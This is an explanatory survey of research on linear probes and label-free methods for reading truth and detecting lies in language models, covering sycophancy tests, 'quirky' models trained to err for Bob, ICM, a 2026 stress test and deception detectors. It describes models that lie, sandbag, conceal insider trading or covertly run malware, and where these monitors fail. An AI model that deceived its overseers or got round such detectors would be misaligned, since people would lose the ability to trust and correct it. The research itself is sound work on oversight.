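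But two probes can point in different directions even when a single direction would serve both tasks. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers:

| Input | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Plain fact, true | (1, 1) |
| Plain fact, false | (−1, −1) |
| Reply to a user, honest | (1, −1) |
| Reply to a user, dishonest | (−1, 1) |

A difference-of-means probe fitted to the facts has the direction (1, 1), and one fitted to the replies has the direction (1, −1). The two directions are at right angles. The fact probe gives both replies a score of 0, so it can't separate them, and the reply probe can't separate the facts. The direction (1, 0) classifies all four inputs correctly. A probe fitted to the facts and replies together has this direction, because the second number averages out.

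### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make this argument for real models. They wrote datasets for five kinds of truth with the help of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, except that they adapted the ethical one from an existing collection:

- definitional, as in "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
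- logical, about what follows from what
- fictional, as in "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, about whether a described action is right.

On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained and tested on the same kind of short statement had an AUROC above 0.95, and probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. These probes transferred much better than those Orgad and colleagues tested, but short statements that are true or false by themselves differ less from each other than sums do from summaries.

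The probes failed on sycophantic answers, which a model changes to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without context. Then they asked again with a short biography of the user, for example one saying that the user has a doctorate in mathematics and believes the answer is (A). If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these answers. A probe trained on sycophantic answers did very well on other sycophantic answers but did not carry over to the five kinds of truth.

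These answers may not be lies. A mathematician's disagreement gives the model some reason to revise its belief, and if it does, a working truth probe should treat the new answer as one the model accepts. The experiment shows that the model's answer changed, but not that the model still represented its first answer as true.

In the other difficult dataset, the user expects falsehoods. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, followed by one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Ying and colleagues therefore count true statements as lies and false ones as honest, so "Paris is in France" would be a lie.

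A probe that reads literal truth would get every one of these labels wrong, giving an AUROC of 0, while one that reads honesty in context would score 1. The ordinary probes again scored about 0.55, so they read neither literal truth nor honesty in context.

In the opposite test, a probe trained on the reversed dataset scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements. That dataset labels true statements as lies, so a probe that learned anything related to literal truth from it should give reversed answers on ordinary statements. The score therefore suggests that the two datasets partly overlap. It is less clear why the ordinary probes didn't give reversed answers on the pretence dataset.

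### Directions that work everywhere and directions that work once

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained for that dataset. So the model has a direction that works for plain facts, sycophantic answers and reversed expectations, but training on only one of these is a poor way to find it. The joint probe was trained on labelled examples of each kind of lie, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

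They looked for general and specific directions in two stages. First they trained a probe on all datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another on what was left, repeating this several times. The first direction correctly classified 85% to 100% of the examples in each dataset. After removing the general directions, along with others that several datasets share, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Each of these probes was still accurate on its own dataset but near chance on the rest.

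They conclude that truth directions range from some that work everywhere, to some that work for a few kinds of truth, to some that work for only one. This would explain why earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions. A probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of these directions, and whether it transfers depends on their proportions.

The evidence seems stronger to me for general directions than for specific ones. A direction that separates true statements from false ones in only one dataset could be a truth direction for that subject, but it could also reflect something about how Gemini writes false definitions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such spurious features.

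Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare two probes. The usual cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, though hidden states hardly vary along most of them. For example, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, which makes them look almost opposite, but they give identical scores to every input if the second number in the hidden state is always 0. The new measure weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, which raises the similarity in this example to 1. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Low cosine similarity between probes is therefore weak evidence that a model has separate notions of truth. The new measure doesn't much reduce the labelling needed, however, because it requires a probe for the new task, and anyone with enough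 labels to train that probe can test the old one directly.

Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make its representation of sycophancy less similar to those of the other kinds of truth. Probes fitted to four of the five kinds (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the 70B model without chat training, but 0.62 in the chat version. Further training can therefore narrow the range of text on which a probe works, so that earlier test results no longer apply.

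Finally, the general direction is best for monitoring, but it may do badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the state a probe reads. Ying and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along various directions while it answered factual questions. Most specific directions increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and the general direction reduced it. The effects were small, and using only factual questions favours directions fitted to facts.

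### Many datasets, few labels from each

Training the probe on varied data is the best-supported remedy. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* tests this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using eight datasets of short-answer questions, story and sentence completion, and summaries. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Asking the model" means prompting it to judge whether an answer is correct.

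| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 | 63.3 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Those plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Those plus the test dataset itself | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 |

The logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA reached 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA questions, but a good score on one dataset barely predicted accuracy on the others. Training on more varied data raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by 15 to 20 points. These probes read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Their accuracy was at least 3 points higher than that of probes that read whole layers.

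About 70% is far from reliable, and the probe's lead over asking the model varies between models. The difference of means beat the better of two output-based methods by almost 13 points for Mistral 7B but by only 1 point for Llama 2 13B Chat.

The last row of the table also suggests how much a probe learns besides truth. On one set of news summaries, logistic regression rose from 66% to 90% once its training data included that set. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

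Variety mattered much more than quantity. Ten examples from each of the 41 datasets, or about 400 labels in all, worked about as well as 800 from each. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), 25 labelled examples from a single dataset were enough to recover 90% of the AUROC that a probe on GPT-2, an old and small model, reached with all the data. Guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so if the full data gave 0.80, then 90% of it would be 0.72, or about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. Someone who can label 500 examples should therefore choose them from as many subjects, formats and kinds of error as possible. They will need more labels for testing, since 25 examples are too few to tell whether a probe is 70% or 85% accurate.

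### Comparing the probe with the model's own answers

Whether a few labels are worth collecting also depends on what the model's output already provides. A paper on this question has circulated under two titles with opposite messages. One version, *Correctness Is a Direction*, covers five models and reports that a direction fitted to 50 labelled questions beats the model's output by up to 32 points on factual questions. The current record, from October 2026, is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). It covers 12 models and gives the answer "Mostly Not". The record lists no earlier version, but the two texts compare the direction with different baselines.

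The five-model text measures output by cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each possible answer. Showing the model all the options with letters and comparing the probabilities of the letters usually works better. In the current version, the direction still beats cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons on three sets of knowledge questions, but it loses all 36 to the best lettered method, by between 3.4 and 26.0 points. The large gains in the five-model text are therefore mostly due to a weak baseline.

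The claim about directions for different knowledge tests has also changed. The five-model text describes them as nearly unrelated. The current text says they are similar, except for the TruthfulQA direction, which is nearly at right angles to the others.

TruthfulQA is also where hidden states did better than output, in 11 of 12 models and by up to 41.3 points. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction fitted to the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of the accuracy. It also worked on separate true and false statements. They suggest that the direction detects whether the answer is true as a standalone sentence, and that larger models come to express this in their output.

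Other recent comparisons found small gains from hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an output-based detector for one Qwen and one Llama model. This raised AUROC by 0.03 and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.005 on a task where the detector was already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted whether an answer would be correct. Hidden states improved these predictions by at most about 3 percentage points over simple prompt features, such as the question's category, and made them slightly worse on obscure questions.

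A probe that predicts correctness may not detect anything specific to the model whose beliefs it is supposed to read. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, so a probe can do well by detecting that a question is easy. Testing whether a probe reads anything specific to one model therefore requires questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

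## Using labels on easy questions to answer hard ones

When people can't label the questions they care about, they can train a probe on easier questions and hope it detects the same property in the harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

To test whether labels on easy questions can help answer hard ones, researchers need hard questions whose answers they know. They sort questions with known answers by difficulty, train on the easy ones, and use the answers to the hard ones only for scoring.

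### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made this test harder by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. When the prompt contains "Bob", it should accept a result only if it is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so "23 + 45 = 78" counts as true and "23 + 45 = 68" as false. In another task, the Bob rule places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. These errors follow a rule, so a probe could learn them.

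Mallen and colleagues made 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) and 12 tasks. They measured difficulty differently for each task. For example, they treated sums as harder when the smaller number was larger, and questions about which hemisphere a city is in as harder when the city had fewer inhabitants. They called the easiest quarter of the questions "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". In the main experiment, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

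They reported how much of a performance gap each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, scored against the correct answers. The ceiling is the AUROC that a probe trained with correct labels reaches on Alice's hard questions. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half of the gap.

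| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 72% |
| Difference of means | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones, unlabelled | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice's easy ones, unlabelled | 54% |
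| Principal component | All questions, unlabelled | 36% |
| CCS | All questions, unlabelled | 15% |

The best labelled probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 while the models gave Bob's answers. The same method recovered 89% of the gap when the name changed but the questions didn't get harder, so the extra difficulty reduced the share recovered by about 14 percentage points.

The main attraction of unlabelled methods is that they can also train on the hard questions, but the last two rows show that doing so made both methods much worse. A likely reason is that Bob's answers are also consistent under negation, so CCS can also find his rule once his questions are in the training data. Even the 54% result depended on knowing which prompts to trust, because someone had to separate Alice's questions from Bob's. Mallen and colleagues also used labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true".

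One advantage of unlabelled methods was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers. If they worked well on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked well on Bob's hard ones. Labelled probes were less predictable because some trained on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90 on the training task, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule requires no labels for Bob's questions.

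CCS was also fragile. With Mistral 7B and a mixture of differently worded prompts, the share of the gap it closed fell from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression's share rose from 63% to 70%.

Mallen and colleagues point out that the correct answer and the model's answer are the same for all of Alice's questions, so the labels can't distinguish a probe that reads the truth from one that reads what the model is about to write. Jayabahu (2026) found an extreme case of this problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, after rewarding Gemma 2 9B for telling an ally the value of a secret bit, a 0 or 1 stated in the prompt, and for telling a rival the opposite. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on the ally's prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival's, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000.

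So the true bit could still be read from the hidden states, although the model might only have copied it from the prompt. Training on both kinds of prompt requires labels from cases where the model deceives someone, which people are least likely to have. But probes trained only on the ally's prompts also reached 1.000 at some earlier layers, which supports Mallen and colleagues' preference for early layers.

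A detector can also be useful without giving the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on each new question. This measure separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Such a detector would warn people that the model was processing a question unusually, but they would still have to find out why.

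### How large the step can be

The evidence on ordinary models is mixed. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU exam questions, where they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. But for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step sums also transferred poorly, with an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step sums.

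These results are compatible if many of the harder exam questions mainly require recalling another fact, while longer sums require the model to work out and keep intermediate results.

Difficulty can also mean different things for people and models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and answer length, had little consistent relation to these estimates.

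They then divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and sometimes made a model worse when the training and test levels were far apart. Hase and colleagues had reported in 2024 that, with both linear probes and fine-tuning, training on easy data worked almost as well for hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues suspect that reliance on human judgements of difficulty explains some of the disagreement in this field.

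People must be able to label the easy questions used to train a probe. If the hard questions are hard only because few people know the facts, they may be no harder for the model, and a probe trained on the easy questions has a good chance of working on them. The probe is less likely to work when the question is whether a long plan has a hidden flaw, because the model may also need many steps to find the flaw.

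### Letting the model label the questions

Researchers can also avoid labels by working with a model's output instead of its hidden states. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, gives every set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

To compute P, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the examples and the other labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logarithms. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true. The constant α is usually 50.

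Suppose the examples are "2 + 2 = 4", "2 + 2 = 5", "3 + 3 = 6" and "3 + 3 = 7". If the labels are true, false, true and false, they match which sums are correct, and the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 when shown the other three. P is then 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels are true, false, false and true, they follow no obvious rule. The model might give each a probability of 0.5, and P is then −2.77. The labels false, true, false and true also follow a rule, but the model has learned from ordinary text what "true" and "false" mean, so it should give these swapped labels a lower probability than the correct ones. ICM therefore doesn't have CCS's problem of deciding which group is true.

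Labelling everything true also makes each label easy to predict, and the penalty for contradictions is often too small to prevent it. With α at 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 2.7 points, while a contradictory pair costs 2. The search therefore also repairs contradictions directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
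3. If this label contradicts another, compare the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape a poor set of labels early on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start, but only an 8% chance by about the 57th step, when T has fallen to 2.

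Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. The table compares the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, a model trained on human-supplied labels, and CCS.

| Task | Human-supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths solutions, Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), Llama 3.1 70B | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Better of two chatbot replies, Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

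The labels for the first two tasks were correct, but those for the chatbot replies came from crowdworkers, who make mistakes. The comparison with CCS favours ICM because fine-tuning can change the whole model, while CCS only fits a linear probe to its hidden states.

As a control, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random. Models shown these labels did substantially worse. ICM's errors seem to follow the model's own understanding of the task, which helps someone who wants to know what the model treats as true. It also means that ICM won't correct a misconception the model holds consistently.

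### A cheaper method that does nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested in 2026 which parts of ICM matter. They found that a much simpler procedure, bootstrapped prompting, worked about as well:

1. Ask the model about a random batch of questions and record its answers.
2. Put eight of these questions into a new prompt, with the model's own answers as labels, and ask about another batch.
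3. Use the new answers as examples in a longer prompt, and so on.

They improved the method by removing contradictions after each round. For a maths question with several proposed solutions, for example, they kept the answer the model scored highest and labelled solutions with other answers as false. This version recovered 83% to 100% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. With fine-tuning, it recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

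Such high figures are less impressive given that examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap in the prompting experiments. Much of the gap must therefore come from the model not understanding what kind of answer the task requires. Wen and colleagues' prompts also ended in an extra space, which may have lowered the scores for direct questions.

ICM's results on TruthfulQA have a more serious problem. The consistency rule used the correct labels, because it required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, so ICM had to label all four true or all four false. If the model recognises that one of them is wrong, the rule ensures that the other three are also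 labelled correctly. This may account for some of the 90.9%.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On chatbot replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished labelling 256 examples. Someone without correct labels to check against could not have known when to stop. The search took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapped prompting labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

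Neither method fully replaces labels when labels are plentiful. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. Their label-free methods improved less, usually not at all, and some fell to nearly chance. They think large training runs teach a model new things, which its own answers can't teach it.

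*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and bootstrapping as versions of one procedure and proves that this procedure works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. That condition is plausible for school maths but hard to check for questions that nobody can answer. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

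### The 2026 stress test

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets make all of these methods look better than they are. In most of them, no property is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these features and tested bootstrapped prompting, CCS, the principal component and a probe trained on easy labels, which came from Marks and Tegmark's comparisons of two numbers. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which had to judge each item without writing out any reasoning.

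Each example in the first dataset pairs a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. In the version with a sycophancy cue, the prompt also attributes one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, much as Alice's opinion did in the earlier experiments on CCS. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. For a small model with unreliable arithmetic, a professor's answer is some evidence of which solution is right, so part of the drop may reflect a real change in what the model represents as true.

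That excuse doesn't apply to the political statements, which came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and were labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly matched political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, all methods except ensembles of principal components still matched leaning better than accuracy. Even the probe trained on numbers, which had nothing to do with politics, did this. The 8-billion-parameter model may have contained little information about the accuracy of some claims, which would have made leaning easier to detect, but a user would have received confident-looking verdicts either way.

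The results were similar on reader comments from a news site. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better.

### When almost all the examples are safe

Someone looking for rare misbehaviour will have many examples of good behaviour and few or no examples of bad behaviour. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while appearing to do its assigned task. They used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and tested whether a method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

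When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the probe trained on easy labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. This probe had never trained on commands, so the shortage of malicious ones couldn't affect it. On the 8B model it scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the unlabelled methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because of prominent properties such as length.

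The score of 0.87 is the best result for easy labels in the stress test, but it may overstate how well the probe recognises attacks. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that noticed only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of

0.58 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.79

without any information about malware. Nothing shows that the probe relied on this, but a cleaner dataset would have commands from the same models in both groups.

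Imbalanced training data is not always harmful, even though CCS subtracts the group averages, which should remove truth when one answer is always right. On the maths solutions, training only on correct ones hurt CCS and the principal component, but training only on incorrect ones worked about as well as training on balanced data, or better. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, and it means the theory can't yet predict which imbalances are safe.

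### Questions without an answer

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgements scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variation in all scores that came from variation among the maths scores:

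relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all)

If the scores for both kinds of item are 2 or −2, each variance is 4 and the relative confidence is 2/4, or 50%. If the political scores are instead 0.5 or −0.5, the relative confidence rises to 2/2.125, or 94%.

No label-free or easy-labelled method reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, and CCS mostly separated maths from politics. A confident reading is therefore weak evidence that a model has an answer at all. This also weakens Burns's proposal to look for a model's own view in confident readings on questions where people have no settled opinion.

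### Combining easy labels with unlabelled questions

Canavan and colleagues hoped that labels on easy questions could keep an unlabelled method from finding the wrong property. They trained one kind of probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions and the ordinary labelled loss on the number comparisons.

Such a probe can still go wrong. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 3 or −3 for political statements, depending on their leaning, and 0 for number comparisons. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies every number comparison correctly. But it scores a false statement with a leaning of 3 as −1 + 3 = 2 and a true statement with a leaning of −3 as 1 − 3 = −2, so it gets both wrong. Its large scores on political statements also help keep the CCS loss low. The easy labels would rule out a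 probe that uses political leaning only if leaning varied among the easy questions.

They also tried ensembles, which add up the scores of many probes. Some used random directions and others the leading principal components, in the hope that at least one would track truth. They set the weights in two ways:

- By consensus, each probe joined the ensemble as it was if it agreed with the current majority on more than half of the examples, and with its sign reversed if it didn't.
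- By easy labels, probes that did better on number comparisons counted for more. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 there got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

Only the ensembles of principal components favoured factual accuracy over political leaning, and they did not solve the corresponding problem with toxic comments. On the mostly safe command sequences, the combined probe and the ensembles scored 0.75 or lower, so using the easy labels alone would have worked better on the 70B model. All of these methods were overconfident about political values.

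### Why nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct labels. Suppose a company uses an unlabelled probe to search 1,000 of its AI's actions for legal violations that people wouldn't notice. Ten actions are violations, but the probe tracks length and flags the ten longest. Reviewers find nothing wrong with these. They would also find nothing wrong with the ten real violations, because they can't recognise violations of this kind, so their review can't reveal that the probe has failed.

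The company could look for indirect signs of trouble, but the experiments show that each of these can be missing:

- A probe can reach a low CCS loss by tracking any property that divides the examples in two.
- Different methods can agree and still be wrong, since most of them followed political leaning on the same statements.
- Good results on easy questions don't rule out failure, because the probe trained on number comparisons followed political leaning too.
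- Confident readings also occur on questions that have no factual answer.

A probe that simulates what a human rater would say could pass all four checks as well.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with the difficulties researchers expect in real use, and they published their own datasets for this purpose. They add that a method could pass such tests and still fail on a difficulty nobody had foreseen.

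## Checking a probe on a model that says what it does not believe

Azaria and Mitchell's experiments contained no clear lies, although their paper's title claims that a language model "knows when it's lying". Most of the false statements came from tables or from ChatGPT, and OPT-6.7b wrote the others while continuing a text, with nothing to suggest that it was trying to mislead anyone. Other researchers inferred something like lying when a probe gave more right answers than the model itself, because the model then seemed to know things it didn't say.

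### Why a probe and an answer disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the answer to which the model gave the highest output probability with the answer that a linear probe, trained on labelled examples, rated most likely to be correct. In the paper's example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct.

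They describe three ways in which a probe can come out ahead:

- Confabulation: the output is confidently wrong, and the probe is close to undecided.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the output on others, but the probe's share is larger.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues use the word because earlier papers did, and don't claim that the models intended anything.

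Only the last of these resembles a lie. Suppose the probe and the output disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the probe assigns a probability of only 55% to each of its answers. If the probe is well calibrated, it will be correct on about 55 questions and the output on about 45, even though the hidden states gave the probe little information about any single question.

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a weighted average of the probe and the output, with the weight chosen using 500 labelled examples.

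| Questions | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the output rarely disagreed confidently, and when they did, the output was right nearly as often as the probe. The gain from combining them on SciQ also shows that each had information the other lacked. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe made many errors there too. But GPT-J's output on CREAK was no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues used a single prompt and think a better one could have improved the results. The apparent deception may just mean that the prompt failed to convey to the model what kind of answer they wanted.

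Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these results don't show how often a newer model conceals what it represents as true. Testing whether a probe would detect this requires a model that is known to lie.

### What it takes to prove a lie

Most researchers in this field define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. To label an answer as a lie, they therefore need evidence of what the model believes as well as the facts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. If the model still represents the sky as blue, it is lying. But it may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the answer as a reflex. A probe that does not flag the answer has missed a lie only in the first case.

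A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of deceptive model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a detector scores poorly on such models, either the detector or the labels could be inaccurate.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

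1. The context states the fact. For example, a search tool reports that a file is missing, and the model tells the user that it found the file.
2. The model gives the opposite answer once the pressure or incentive to lie is gone.
3. The model did well in training that required it to learn the fact.

Labelling what a model says is easy, because anyone can check it by reading the transcript. Labels for what it believes are less reliable, because a prompt can change a belief as well as an answer. A model told to act as a company's spokesperson may represent the company's claims as true while playing that role.

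Requiring proof of what the model believes also makes the test easier than real use. The test's builders must uncover each hidden belief by some method, so the test can include only lies that some method already detects.

The definition also doesn't require any intention to mislead. In a post about a lie-detection contest it entered in July 2026, EleutherAI cites a reply in which a model states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer, and then places the city in Luxembourg. The reply counts as a lie under the definition, even though it would fool nobody.

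Even with sound labels, a detector can succeed without reading the model's belief. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one" to all of them. The wording of the reply can't show which denials are false, but three other language models, acting as judges, still distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question correctly predicted this even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models are trained on much the same text, so a judge can use its own ability to answer a question to guess whether another model can. A probe trained on these denials might likewise detect easy questions, as Ashuach and colleagues suspected of probes that predict correctness.

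### Lies on instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They put true scientific facts after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and trained logistic regression to distinguish the two contexts. Since every fact was true, the labels recorded only which instruction was given. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several such probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations (sandbagging).

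They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. The code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. Suppose 95 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each and low scores, and five have ten tokens each and high scores. The high-scoring tokens make up 0.3% of the total, so a cut-off that 1% of tokens exceed would flag all five short responses, which is 5% of the ordinary responses instead of the intended 1%. The correction doesn't affect AUROC.

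Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains several kinds of lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe its settings in detail in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* In one setting, the system prompt instructs the model to deceive, and a wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. In two others, the model chooses to lie to a user who has harmful intentions, either by denying that it knows something or by picking an answer it wouldn't normally give. Liars' Bench also includes models trained to hide what they assume about a user's gender.

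Kretschmar and colleagues found that detectors, including the Apollo probe, were close to chance in many of these settings. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 50%. In the 2026 contest, which used the same definition of a lie, all five linear probes that EleutherAI examined afterwards were reversed on at least one dataset. Its best entry reached an average AUROC of 0.945, but the version without access to hidden states reached 0.926, mainly by checking facts.

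Cooney and colleagues also collected instructed lies, from 31 openly available models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and 64 prompts that led it to lie through direct orders, pressure or role-play. Half of the prompts also told it to keep lying if challenged. They tested four detectors:

- the Apollo probe
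- Did-You-Lie, a new probe that reads the hidden state at the model's yes or no when asked whether it has just lied
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning but not the instruction to lie.

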